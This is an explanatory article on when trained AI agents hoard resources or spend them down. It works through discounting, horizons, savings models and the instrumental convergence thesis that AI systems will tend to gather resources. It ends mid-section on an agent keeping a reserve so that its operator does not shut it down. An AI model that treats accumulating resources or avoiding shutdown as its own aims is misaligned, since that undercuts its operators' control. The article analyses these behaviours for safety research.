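# When trained agents hoard resources and when they spend them down

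## What is hoarding, and why would an artificial agent do it?

In the study of artificial agents, hoarding means holding more of a resource than the agent's objective calls for. Many tasks give an agent a supply of some resource, such as a delivery robot's battery charge, a trading program's cash, or the computing time budgeted to an assistant built on a language model. At each step the agent uses some of the resource and keeps the rest. The amount it holds at a given moment is its stock. A large stock may be a mistake or a sensible preparation, depending on the agent's objective and how long it has to achieve it.

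Instrumental convergence is a prediction from AI safety research that AI systems with very different goals will tend to gather resources, because resources are useful for nearly all of those goals. To test this prediction, researchers have to distinguish gathering that serves a goal from gathering that does not. Most of the terms for making this distinction come from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, discounting and the horizon

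Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. If the agent has a stock of resources, the size of the stock is part of the state, so an action both brings some reward now and changes what the agent can do later.

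A good policy brings a high total of reward over time, but the total usually gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards. Value is easy to confuse with reward, and Bista (2026) puts this confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The difference is especially important for stored resources, because a state with a full storehouse can have a high value while bringing no reward.

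When γ = 0, only the first term of the sum remains. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes such an agent, which has no reason to walk towards an object if the reward comes only on arrival. As γ rises, later rewards count for more. An agent's horizon is the number of steps that count for it. Any γ above 0 gives every future step some weight, so researchers use a rough figure called the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step for ever. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so agents with these values look about 10 and 100 steps ahead.

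This is a rule of thumb, since at γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps and still has 37% of it at 100 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99. How much time a horizon covers also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 covers roughly 100 minutes for an agent that acts once a minute and 100 days for one that acts once a day. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, therefore fixes a window of physical time first and calculates γ from it.

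Instead of discounting the future gradually, some tasks have a finite horizon, a last step after which nothing counts. An agent that knows when the last step is has no use for resources left over after it, so its stock should normally fall as that step approaches (the end-of-run drawdown).

Raising the discount factor γ can change which action is best, and raising it further can change it back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can take 10 points at once or follow a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. The second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent takes the 10 points because it discounts the 50 too heavily. A moderately patient agent takes the path because it discounts the loss more than the gain. A very patient agent takes the 10 points because the loss nearly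 cancels the gain. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) observe in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that such shifts are possible only where an agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. An agent that can either use its resources or make them grow faces that choice at every step.

### Where an agent gets its objective

An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with no information about which actions lead to reward. It tries actions and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions with better long-run results more likely. The designers choose both the reward and the discount factor γ. After training, the agent does not need to calculate with either, because both have already shaped its policy.

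Those habits can fall short of the best policy, and the choice of γ is one possible cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that learn to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. With γ at the standard 0.99, their performance tended to drop once a run was longer than the effective horizon of 100 steps. The paper's conjecture is that the agents almost ignored rewards beyond that horizon during training. Raising γ makes learning harder, because credit for each reward must then be divided among more actions. Designers therefore have a practical reason to set γ lower than would suit the task. An agent trained that way may use up a stock too early for the task as a whole, even though its behaviour is right for the discounted sum it learned from.

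Language-model agents, by contrast, usually get their objective from a user. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a setup in which the user states the objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds back the results. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train these models too. Chen and colleagues mention training on human feedback and on answers that a program can check. But the rewards in that training were usually for other tasks, so any discounting the developers used there doesn't determine how much weight a model now running a business should give to next month's cash. For that, the agent relies mostly on its prompt. A deadline in the prompt gives the agent a horizon. If the prompt contains neither a deadline nor any indication of how to weigh early results against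 late ones, several policies may fit the instructions equally well.

### The seed-corn example

An agent might have a store of corn. Each season it can eat a sack, plant it, or leave it in the barn. Eating a sack gives one unit of reward. A planted sack becomes two by the next season, and a sack in the barn remains one. The growth factor, A, is the number of units that one unit becomes over a step, so A is 2 for planted corn and 1 for corn in the barn.

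| Term | Meaning | With corn |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Any growth of the stock, whatever the reason for it | The agent has more sacks than last season |
| Investing | Using part of the stock now in a way that yields more of it later | Planting |
| Idle holding | Keeping a stock that earns nothing in the meantime | Leaving sacks in the barn |
| Spending down | Using the stock for what the agent values, so that it falls | Eating more than the harvest replaces |
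| Hoarding | Holding more than the best policy for the stated objective would hold | Depends on the objective, the yield, the risks and the seasons left |

The first four terms describe what happens to the corn, so an observer could apply them by watching the barn and the field. Judging that an agent is hoarding requires comparing its policy with the best policy.

Suppose the agent starts with 10 sacks and has five seasons. If it plants everything four times, its stock goes from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and finally 160 sacks, all of which it eats in the fifth season. With γ = 0.9 those 160 sacks are worth 0.9⁴ × 160, or about 105 units of reward from the point of view of the first season, against 10 for eating the corn at once. Planting is the best policy, and the sixteenfold accumulation is not hoarding. With γ = 0.4 the same 160 sacks are worth only about 4 units. The best policy is then to eat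 all 10 sacks immediately, and an agent that plants them is hoarding in the strict sense, although it does exactly what the patient agent does. (In this simplest case, where every sack eaten counts as much as the last, planting wins when γ × A is greater than 1.)

Under these rules, an agent gains nothing by leaving sacks in the barn. If the harvest can fail, however, a few stored sacks may keep the agent alive through a bad year. Such a reserve is precautionary saving. It is idle holding because it earns nothing in an ordinary year, but the best policy may still include it. An agent that holds forty sacks when the risk justifies only five is hoarding the other thirty-five.

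In the fifth and final season, the best policy is to eat everything, because there is nothing left to prepare for. An agent that finishes with forty sacks in the barn has hoarded them. Planting the sacks in the fifth season is also hoarding, even though it is an investment, because the harvest would come in a sixth season that does not count.

All these judgments depend on a stated objective. If a user tells a language-model agent to eat as much corn as possible within five seasons, leaving forty sacks uneaten is plainly an error. If the instruction is only to manage the farm well, the forty sacks might be a reserve for whoever takes over.

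### The instrumental convergence thesis

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to a final goal, which it values for its own sake. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain common "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) lists the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says agents will want them because having more makes almost any goal easier to reach.

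The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining certain instrumental values makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Philosophers still dispute how much of the claim is true. Tarsney finds an element of truth in the related claim about power, but doubts that it will help much in predicting what agents do.

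Even if the thesis is true, it gives an agent a reason to gather resources but no rule for when to stop gathering and start using them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) contains the shortest version of the argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more. But more resources help only if the agent uses them. A chess program that rents a thousand computers and never runs a search on them plays no better than before.

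An earlier essay comes closer to addressing timing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) says that agents will prefer to acquire resources quickly, because they can then use them for longer and can keep others from using them first. The first reason assumes that agents begin using the resources soon. The essay also proposes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent divides resources among its parts until a little more would contribute equally in each. Someone could extend the principle from parts to periods, so that an extra sack of corn is worth as much eaten now as kept for later. But how much to keep would then depend on γ, the growth factor and the time remaining, and the essay doesn't specify any of them.

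Bostrom gives more weight to the resources an agent must use up to gather more. A superintelligent agent without rivals could send out a single self-reproducing space probe and gather resources while using very few of its own, so expansion might be worthwhile even if each addition did little good. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking that there really are 32, provided that acquiring them had no relevant downside and no other action served its goal better. Agents that can't expand so easily may often find that gathering more resources isn't worth the resources it would use up, and the same may hold for agents with equally powerful competitors. By this reasoning, most agents that exist today would have to weigh gathering resources against using them.

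In a note, Bostrom asks whether an agent that discounts the future exponentially would eventually stop expanding, given that the speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow. It would not, because discounting reduces the present value of the resources spent on a probe launched far in the future as much as it reduces the present value of what the probe will bring in, apart from a constant factor. That factor matters for the choice between keeping and spending, because the agent spends resources on the probe before receiving the yield, and the factor contains the discount for that delay. If the agent is impatient enough or the yield small enough, the probe is not worth launching at any date, just as planting is not worthwhile for the agent with γ = 0.4. Even when the probe is worth launching, the argument doesn't settle how much of its resources the agent will use in each period and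 how much it will put back into expansion. Formal versions of the thesis can bypass this question. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), for example, treats resources as "never detrimental" and counts only the final state of the world, so delaying their use does not in itself reduce the value of the outcome.

If the corn example has no last season and γ is still 0.9, planting a sack and eating the harvest a season later is always better than eating the sack today. Each decision to plant therefore looks like sound instrumental reasoning, but an agent that plants every season accumulates corn without limit and never receives any reward, which is the worst possible result.

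An agent that has a well-defined objective and reasons perfectly about how to achieve it never hoards in the strict sense, because it holds exactly what the best policy would hold. The thesis therefore predicts that agents will accumulate resources in many situations, but hoarding needs a further explanation. An agent that hoards may have learned its habits in runs that were longer or riskier than the current one, or it may have lost track of a deadline in its prompt. Training may also have given it a final goal that nobody stated, such as having a large stock for its own sake, and its behaviour would then be correct by the standard of that goal.

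## When does it pay to save, and when to spend?

In the corn example, planting was worthwhile when the discount factor times the growth factor, γ × A, was greater than 1. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) find the same comparison behind decisions in evolutionary biology, psychology, economics and reinforcement learning. A reward may grow if the agent waits, but the agent gives a later reward less weight. The agent should wait while the reward's growth rate is above the discount rate, and act when the two are equal.

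### A single moment of collection

The rule is easiest to see when the agent collects a reward only once and has to decide when, which Tannira and Bettencourt call a point problem. The present value of the reward is its size multiplied by the weight for the delay, so waiting raises the value as long as the size grows by a larger percentage than the weight shrinks. In reinforcement learning, the weight is multiplied by γ at every step. The discount rate is therefore −ln γ, which is about 10.5% a step when γ = 0.90 and about 1% when γ = 0.99.

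*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which an agent can take 10 points now or 200 points four steps later. The later reward is 20 times larger, which works out to growth by a factor of about 2.11 per step, so waiting should be the better choice when the discount factor γ is above 1/2.11, or about 0.47. This is consistent with the paper's figures, which put the present value of the later reward at 5.12 points when γ = 0.4 and 12.5 points when γ = 0.5.

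If the growth rate and the discount rate are both constant, an agent that has reason to wait at one step has the same reason at every later step. There is a best time to collect only if growth slows relative to discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt give the example of a reward that grows by the same amount at every step, so its percentage growth falls over time. With a discount rate of 5%, the best time to collect is step 20. At step 15, waiting another five steps increases the reward by 33%, more than the 28% needed to offset the discounting. At step 20, waiting five more steps would add only 25%, less than the 28% needed, so the agent should collect. In this example, the best time is 1 divided by the discount rate, which is close to the effective horizon.

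### A stock that grows by 5% a step

Suppose an agent holds k units and spends x of them, and the remainder grows by the factor A before the next step. The next stock, k′, is

k′ = A(k − x)

Let A be 1.05 and the initial stock 100 units. Suppose each unit spent brings one unit of reward, however many the agent spends at once. A unit spent now is worth 1. If the agent instead keeps the unit for one step, it becomes 1.05 units with a present value of 1.05γ.

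With γ = 0.90, that value is 0.945, so the agent should spend all 100 units immediately. With γ = 0.99, it is 1.0395, so the agent should keep everything. The same comparison applies at every later step. If the run lasts ten steps, the agent with γ = 0.99 spends nothing for nine steps while its stock grows to 155 units, then spends it all at the tenth, for a present value of 142.

If there is no deadline, an agent that always waits to spend gains nothing, like one that replants all its corn every season. Spending at any given step is worse than spending one step later, so no policy can maximise the designer's objective.

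The threshold is γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An agent with γ = 0.95 spends its whole stock at the first step, while an agent with γ = 0.96 spends nothing until the last, even though their effective horizons are similar, at 20 and 25 steps.

### Diminishing returns and gradual spending

This all-or-nothing behaviour depends on every unit bringing the same reward. Usually the first units are the most useful. An agent may solve most of a problem with its first hour of computing time and gain very little from the tenth. With diminishing returns, an agent that saves everything for one moment gains little from much of it, so it does better to spread its spending over time.

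Tannira and Bettencourt call the result a path problem, because the agent has to choose a whole course of spending. They show that the original rule still applies to each small unit of the stock. The agent can improve its plan by moving a unit to a step where it would bring more present value. As the agent moves more units there, the reward from each additional unit falls. The plan is best when no further move would increase its present value.

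A common model of diminishing returns is a logarithmic reward, ln x. One more unit then adds about 1/x, so it adds half as much to spending of 20 as to spending of 10. Suppose the agent spends slightly less now and slightly more at the next step. For each unit moved, it loses 1/x now and gains A units at the next step, each worth γ × 1/x′. In the best plan, the loss and the gain are equal:

1/x = γA × 1/x′, and therefore x′ = γA × x

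Spending grows by 3.95% a step when γ = 0.99 and shrinks by 5.5% a step when γ = 0.90. The equation doesn't determine how much the agent should spend at the first step, so the agent has to work that out by dividing up its initial stock.

A unit kept for j steps becomes Aʲ units. If first-step spending is x₀, the plan calls for (γA)ʲ × x₀ units at step j, so the agent must set aside γʲ × x₀ units of its initial stock to pay for them. The amounts for all the steps have to add up to the stock:

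k = x₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = x₀/(1 − γ), and therefore x₀ = (1 − γ)k

The agent spends a share 1 − γ of its stock at every step, so the stock is multiplied by A × γ from one step to the next. With γ = 0.90, it spends 10 of its 100 units and has 94.5 units at the next step. With γ = 0.99, it spends one unit and has 103.95. After 100 steps, the first agent has about a third of a unit left and the second has about 4,800 units. Both follow the best policy for their objective, so neither is hoarding.

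We also need the division of the initial stock to rule out a form of hoarding that comparing neighbouring steps can't detect. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 starts by spending half a unit instead of one, then increases its spending by the correct 3.95% a step. Moving a little spending from one step to the next would never improve this plan. Yet 50 of the original 100 units are enough to fund all of its spending, and the other 50 grow for ever without bringing any reward. Economists exclude such plans with the transversality condition, which limits the present value of the stock in the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that this condition eliminates paths that pass the step-by-step test but save too much.

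### How a higher return affects spending

With a logarithmic reward, the share the agent spends, 1 − γ, doesn't depend on the growth factor. The agent with γ = 0.99 spends 1% of its stock whether the rest grows by 5% or 50%. A higher return is a reason to save more, because each saved unit produces more, but also a reason to spend more now, because the agent is richer. Johns Hopkins University's lecture notes *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* call these the substitution effect and the income effect, and the two cancel exactly when the reward is logarithmic.

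The notes solve the problem for a family of reward functions in which the extra reward from one more unit is x^(−η). The number η measures how quickly returns diminish. It is 0 when reward is proportional to spending and 1 when reward is logarithmic. Without a deadline, the best share to spend is

1 − (γA)^(1/η) / A

and the stock changes by the factor (γA)^(1/η) at each step. If η is 2, the patient agent spends 2.9% of its stock instead of 1%, and the impatient agent spends 7.4% instead of 10%. Both have moved closer to 4.8%, the share that would leave the stock constant when A is 1.05, because an agent with sharply diminishing returns gains little from making its spending uneven. The income effect is also stronger for this patient agent. If the growth factor rises from 1.05 to 1.10, the share it spends rises from 2.9% to 5.1%.

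Without a deadline, the stock grows when γA is greater than 1 and shrinks when γA is less than 1. The value of η affects how quickly the stock changes but not its direction. If η is below about 0.79, however, returns diminish so slowly that the agent with γ = 0.99 again has no best policy without a deadline, because it always gains by postponing more spending.

### What a deadline changes

If n steps remain, including the present one, the agent only has to divide its stock among n steps. With a logarithmic reward, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … stops after n terms, and the share to spend now is

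(1 − γ) / (1 − γⁿ)

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps left, the share to spend is 10.5%, compared with 1% when there is no deadline. It rises to 20% with five steps left, 50% with two and 100% at the last step. The share rises because the agent has fewer steps left to save for, even though it is as patient as before.

Whether an agent saves depends on how many steps remain. When A is 1.05, the stock grows only if the agent spends less than 4.8% of it in a step. The agent with γ = 0.99 spends less than that as long as at least 24 steps remain. In a run of 100 steps, its stock grows for 77 steps, from 100 units to about 643, and falls to zero over the last 23. In a run of ten steps, its stock falls from the start, by 6% at the first step, which is slightly faster than for an agent with γ = 0.90 and no deadline. Someone who watched only the first few steps of the short run could easily mistake the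 patient agent for an impatient one.

Johns Hopkins University's *The Envelope Condition and the Perfect Foresight CRRA Model* plots the share over a 50-step run. The share stays close to its no-deadline value for most of the run, then rises sharply. A patient agent should begin adjusting to a deadline much earlier than an impatient one. With a logarithmic reward and γ = 0.90, the share stays within 10% of its no-deadline value until about 23 steps before the end. With γ = 0.99, it leaves that range about 240 steps before the end.

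### Stocks that spoil or earn nothing

Spoilage reduces the growth factor. If 5% of what the agent keeps spoils at each step, the growth factor falls from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. With γ = 0.99, γA is then about 0.988. An agent with proportional reward that would have kept everything should now spend everything immediately. Spoilage of about 3.8% would bring it to the threshold, where γA = 1. An agent with logarithmic reward still spends 1% of its stock a step, but the stock shrinks by 1.2% a step instead of growing by almost 4%.

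Tannira and Bettencourt point out that spoilage affects the rule in the same way as a higher discount rate. They expect people to appear less patient about food than about money, even if their underlying patience is the same, because food perishes and money can earn interest. This complicates tests of hoarding, because slow growth is hard to tell apart from impatience in an agent's behaviour.

A stock that neither spoils nor grows has a growth factor of 1. Economists call the problem of using it up "cake eating". If reward is proportional to spending, any agent with a discount factor γ below 1 should spend the whole stock at once. If returns diminish, it should spend a constant share of what remains at each step. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, a lesson on the problem, shows that this share falls as γ rises or as returns diminish more sharply. With a logarithmic reward and γ = 0.99, the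 share is 1%.

The problem has no solution if the agent doesn't discount and has no deadline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an argument attributed to the mathematician David Gale. With diminishing returns, an agent can improve any unequal division of the cake by making it more equal, but an equal division among infinitely many steps leaves nothing for any of them. A deadline makes the problem solvable. With γ = 1 and ten steps, the agent should eat a tenth of the original cake at each step.

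Keeping an idle stock can also be right if the units become more useful over time. Tannira and Bettencourt discuss the economist Harold Hotelling's model of a mine, whose ore doesn't grow but may rise in price. If the profit on each unit rises faster than the owner's discount rate, the owner should leave the ore in the ground. An agent with a fixed budget of computing time would face a similar choice if better software made each hour 5% more productive at every step. With proportional reward and γ = 0.99, it should wait. With a logarithmic reward, the improvement adds the same amount to the reward at a given step however many hours the agent uses, so it doesn't change the best spending plan.

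### Returns that fall as the stock grows

A stock rarely grows by 5% a step at every size, because a farm runs out of good land and a trading program runs out of good trades. Suppose z units kept for one step become z + √z units. If the agent keeps 100 units, keeping one more adds about 1.05 units to the next step's stock, as before. If it keeps 2,500, keeping one more adds only about 1.01.

The growth-versus-discount rule applies to this extra unit, so the agent should add to the stock until γ times the growth factor of one more unit equals 1. It should keep about 2,450 units when γ = 0.99 and about 20 when γ = 0.90.

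If reward is proportional to spending, the agent moves its stock to the target level as fast as it can. The patient agent spends nothing for about 80 steps, until it has 2,450 units, then keeps that stock and spends the yield of 49.5 units a step. The impatient agent immediately spends about 80 of its 100 units, keeps 20, and then spends the yield of 4.5 units a step. The first few units are so productive that even an impatient agent may have a reason to keep part of its stock indefinitely.

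Tannira and Bettencourt describe the same pattern in animals. If an animal's number of offspring is proportional to the energy it spends on reproduction, its best strategy is to put all its energy into growth until a certain size, and then all into reproduction. Higher mortality acts as a higher discount rate, so the best adult size is smaller.

Falling returns also limit how much a patient agent accumulates. With no deadline, the stock of an agent with γ = 0.99 and a logarithmic reward grows forever if the growth factor stays at 1.05, but approaches a limit if returns fall as the stock grows. Predicting that agents will accumulate resources without limit therefore requires assumptions about both their patience and returns at large scale.

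### A minimum level of spending

Some agents must spend a minimum amount at every step to continue. For example, a company's software agent may need to pay for its server. Suppose the growth factor is again 1.05, the agent must spend at least 4 units a step, and its reward is logarithmic in the amount it spends above 4.

The agent needs 84 units to spend the minimum of 4 units a step for ever, because the 80 left after each step grow back to 84. The other 16 of its 100 units are free, and it spends the same fraction of them as it would of its whole stock if there were no minimum. With γ = 0.99, it spends 4 units plus 1% of 16, or 4.16. With γ = 0.90, it spends 4 units plus 10% of 16, or 5.6. The patient agent's stock grows by 0.6% a step, compared with 3.95% without the minimum. The impatient agent's stock shrinks by 0.9% a step, compared with 5.5% without the minimum.

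The closer an agent is to the minimum, the less its behaviour reveals about its patience. Tannira and Bettencourt use a similar model to explain why poor people often appear impatient in studies. People close to subsistence can barely save, so a standard measurement will give them a high discount rate whatever their actual preferences.

The minimum also gives the impatient agent a reason to hold a large stock, which it never lets fall below 84 units. Without the minimum, it would eventually spend almost everything. It needs this reserve even when it knows exactly what will happen, so any precautionary saving comes on top of it.

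### The Keynes–Ramsey rule

Economists have studied these questions since Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He began with a nation that lasts forever and doesn't discount later enjoyment, because he considered such discounting "ethically indefensible". To make the problem solvable, he assumed a maximum level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and a nation that tries to minimise its total shortfall from Bliss over time.

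The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short argument for the solution. Suppose a nation saves £z a year. If it saves £1 less this year, it will reach next year's position 1/z of a year late. This delays its whole approach to Bliss by the same amount, so it loses 1/z times the present shortfall from Bliss. In the best plan, this loss equals the enjoyment from spending the extra £1. The amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from one more pound of spending, must therefore equal the present shortfall.

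Ramsey's rule calls for a great deal of saving. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. But a nation that has reached Bliss can stop saving, because it has no use for more. Similarly, if an agent could reach its maximum reward with finite spending, accumulating more than that would be useless.

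Later in the paper, Ramsey added a discount rate. The result, in its modern form, is the Keynes–Ramsey rule:

growth rate of spending = (return on an extra unit − discount rate) / η

Here the return is net of any spoilage, and η again measures how quickly returns from spending diminish. This is the growth-versus-discount rule for a stock the agent uses gradually. Spending should start low and grow if the return exceeds the discount rate, and start high and fall if the return is lower. When the two are equal, spending and the stock stay constant. Ramsey noted that a nation might take centuries to reach this state.

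He also considered families that discount the future at different rates. In the eventual equilibrium, the patient families would reach Bliss and the impatient ones would be at the subsistence level. Patient agents would likewise end up with most of the resources in a mixed population, even if they were rare at first.

The rule can justify saving rates that look excessive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a model in which capital earns 5% a year and well-being is the logarithm of spending. The best policy is to save 40% of output if the discount rate is 3%, and 98% if it is 0.1%. The entry calls the 98% figure "outlandish", especially because it is the same for a nation with very little capital. By the same formula, the agent with γ = 0.99 in the stock example saves about 79% of its yield. An observer therefore needs to know the objective and the return before treating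 a high saving rate as evidence of hoarding.

### Turnpikes

When returns fall with size and the run has an end, the best path usually has three phases. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) states the classical result that, if the run is long enough, the best path approaches the ideal constant level, stays close to it for a large fraction of the time, and moves away only in the final periods. Economists compare this level to a turnpike, or toll motorway, because on a long journey it is worth driving out of the way to reach the motorway and staying on it until close to the destination.

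In the example with a yield of √z and γ = 0.99, the agent is at the turnpike when it keeps about 2,450 units. With proportional reward and a run of several hundred steps, the agent builds up to that level, spends only the yield, and then spends the whole stock of about 2,500 units at the last step. With a logarithmic reward, it spends something at every step, approaches the same level more slowly, and spreads the final drawdown over many steps. A run of 40 steps is too short for either agent to reach the turnpike.

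Ramsey described a similar course for a person with a long but finite life, who saves at first and spends the savings later, a phase he called "splashing". The amount left at the end depends on how much the person wants to leave to heirs. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) gives an example in which leftover money has no value, so the best path ends with none. The survey *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) helps to explain the difference. Its analysis of a fish-harvesting problem shows that a path leaves the turnpike when the conditions at the end of the run don't match it. If an agent's instructions give leftover resources the same value they have on the turnpike, the agent has no reason to draw them down.

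The result also holds in the standard model of reinforcement learning. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) covers Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and actions. Each has a "turnpike integer". When more steps than this remain, the best action now is also a best action when there is no deadline. Telling an agent the deadline should therefore make no difference to a well-chosen action until the number of remaining steps falls to that integer.

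But trained agents are rarely exactly optimal. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) notes that, with discounting, near-optimal paths are guaranteed to follow the turnpike only for a limited time. Mistakes in the distant future have little effect on the discounted total. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight. An agent could therefore hold far too much or too little of a resource late in a long run and still score almost perfectly on its training objective.

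### Predictions for an agent that follows the best policy

The table gives the best policy for an agent that starts with 100 units and knows the growth factor and the deadline. Falling returns are as in the √z example, and a long deadline means several hundred steps.

| Growth of what is kept | γ | Deadline | Reward proportional to spending | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a step | 0.90 | None | Spend everything at once | Spend 10% a step; the stock shrinks by 5.5% a step |
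| 5% a step | 0.99 | None | No best policy; always postponing spending brings nothing | Spend 1% a step; the stock grows by about 4% a step |
| 5% a step | 0.90 | 10 steps | Spend everything at once | Spend 15% at first and a rising share later; the stock falls throughout |
| 5% a step | 0.99 | 10 steps | Keep everything until the last step, then spend it all | Spend 10.5% at first and a rising share later; the stock falls throughout |
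| 5% a step | 0.99 | 100 steps | Keep everything until the last step, then spend it all | Spend 1.6% at first; the stock grows for 77 steps, then falls to zero |
| None | 0.99 | None | Spend everything at once | Spend 1% a step; the stock shrinks by 1% a step |
| 5% a step, then 5% spoils | 0.99 | None | Spend everything at once | Spend 1% a step; the stock shrinks by 1.2% a step |
| Falling returns | 0.90 | None | Spend about 80 units at once, then only the yield | Draw down gradually until about 20 units are kept each step |
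| Falling returns | 0.99 | None | Spend nothing until about 2,450 units can be kept, then spend only the yield | Build up gradually towards the same level |
| Falling returns | 0.99 | Long | Build up, live off the yield, then spend everything at the last step | Build up gradually, stay near the level, then draw down over many steps |
| 5% a step, with a minimum spend of 4 units | 0.90 | None | Spend 20 units at once, then 4 a step | Spend 5.6 units at first, falling towards 4; the stock falls towards 84 units |

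## How does the danger of running out change the choice?

The agents in the last table save whenever growth outweighs discounting, because they know exactly what will happen. Most tasks are less predictable. A user may cancel a project without warning, or an unexpected bill may empty an account. How such risks affect saving depends on the kind of danger. If the agent can't influence the danger, it should spend sooner. If an empty stock would end the run, a reserve may be worth keeping. An agent that can't lose more than it holds may do best to gamble when it is poor and has little time left.

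### A constant risk works like a discount factor

Suppose there is a chance h at every step that the task ends, whatever the agent does. The chance that it is still running after t steps is (1 − h)ᵗ. The agent collects a reward r at step t only if the task has lasted that long, so the reward's expected value now is

(1 − h)ᵗ × r

A constant risk h of cancellation at each step gives future reward the same weight as a discount factor of γ = 1 − h. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this equivalence holds for every policy in a Markov decision process. A γ of 0.99 can therefore represent either impatience or a 1% risk of cancellation at each step, and the best policy is the same in both cases.

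An agent that is both impatient and at risk multiplies the two weights. If γ is 0.99 and the task has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. An agent with proportional reward and unspent units that grow by 5% a step should then spend everything at once, because the risk has the same effect as the 5% spoilage in the earlier example.

With a logarithmic reward, the stock also shrinks equally fast in both cases, but the agent at risk of cancellation spends about 6% of it per step instead of 1%. An observer would have to measure spending as well as the stock to tell the two situations apart.

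Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, though a flock of crows might eat them first. The bird can't reduce this risk by saving or spending. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the bird should discount the berries at the crows' rate of arrival.

### When the agent doesn't know the risk

Suppose a task's risk of ending at each step is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. The chance that it ends at the first step is 10.5%, the average of the two. But a task with a 20% risk will probably end early, so one that is still running probably has the lower risk. The chance of ending at the next step falls to 3% after ten steps and 1.3% after 20.

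The weight on future rewards therefore falls quickly at first and more slowly later. If the possible hazard rates λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging the survival probability over all of them gives

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern psychologists often find in people and animals. With k = 0.05, a reward 100 steps away keeps a sixth of its weight. If the agent knew the hazard rate was 0.05, the same reward would keep less than 1%.

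Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in Pathworld, a simple environment where an agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path number i takes i² steps and earns i points, so longer paths give a larger reward but expose the agent to more danger. When the agent's assumption about the hazard was right, hyperbolic discounting estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. But an agent with a well-chosen γ of 0.975 still picked the right path. When the agent assumed a k half the true value, the error of the hyperbolic estimates rose to 0.814. In Atari games, acting on hyperbolic rather than exponential values made no significant difference.

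Dasgupta and Maskin point out that an agent facing an uncertain hazard should become more patient over time, because it should lower its estimate of the risk as time passes and nothing goes wrong. This is the opposite of the behavior often associated with hyperbolic discounting, where people plan to save and then change their minds, such as those who set money aside for Christmas and spend it in the summer. In the example with risks of 1% and 20%, an agent with γ = 0.99 and a logarithmic reward should spend 3.6% of its stock at the first step, but only 2% if it is still running 20 steps later. If it instead spends savings it had planned to keep, the uncertain hazard can't be the reason. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest uncertainty about when a reward will arrive as an explanation.

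### When a reserve keeps the agent running

The calculation changes if holding a stock protects the agent from being shut down. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of receiving a bill for 5 units at the next step, and its operator will shut it down if it can't pay. The agent's reward is proportional to its spending, γ is 0.99, and units it keeps earn nothing. Without the risk of a bill, it should spend everything now.

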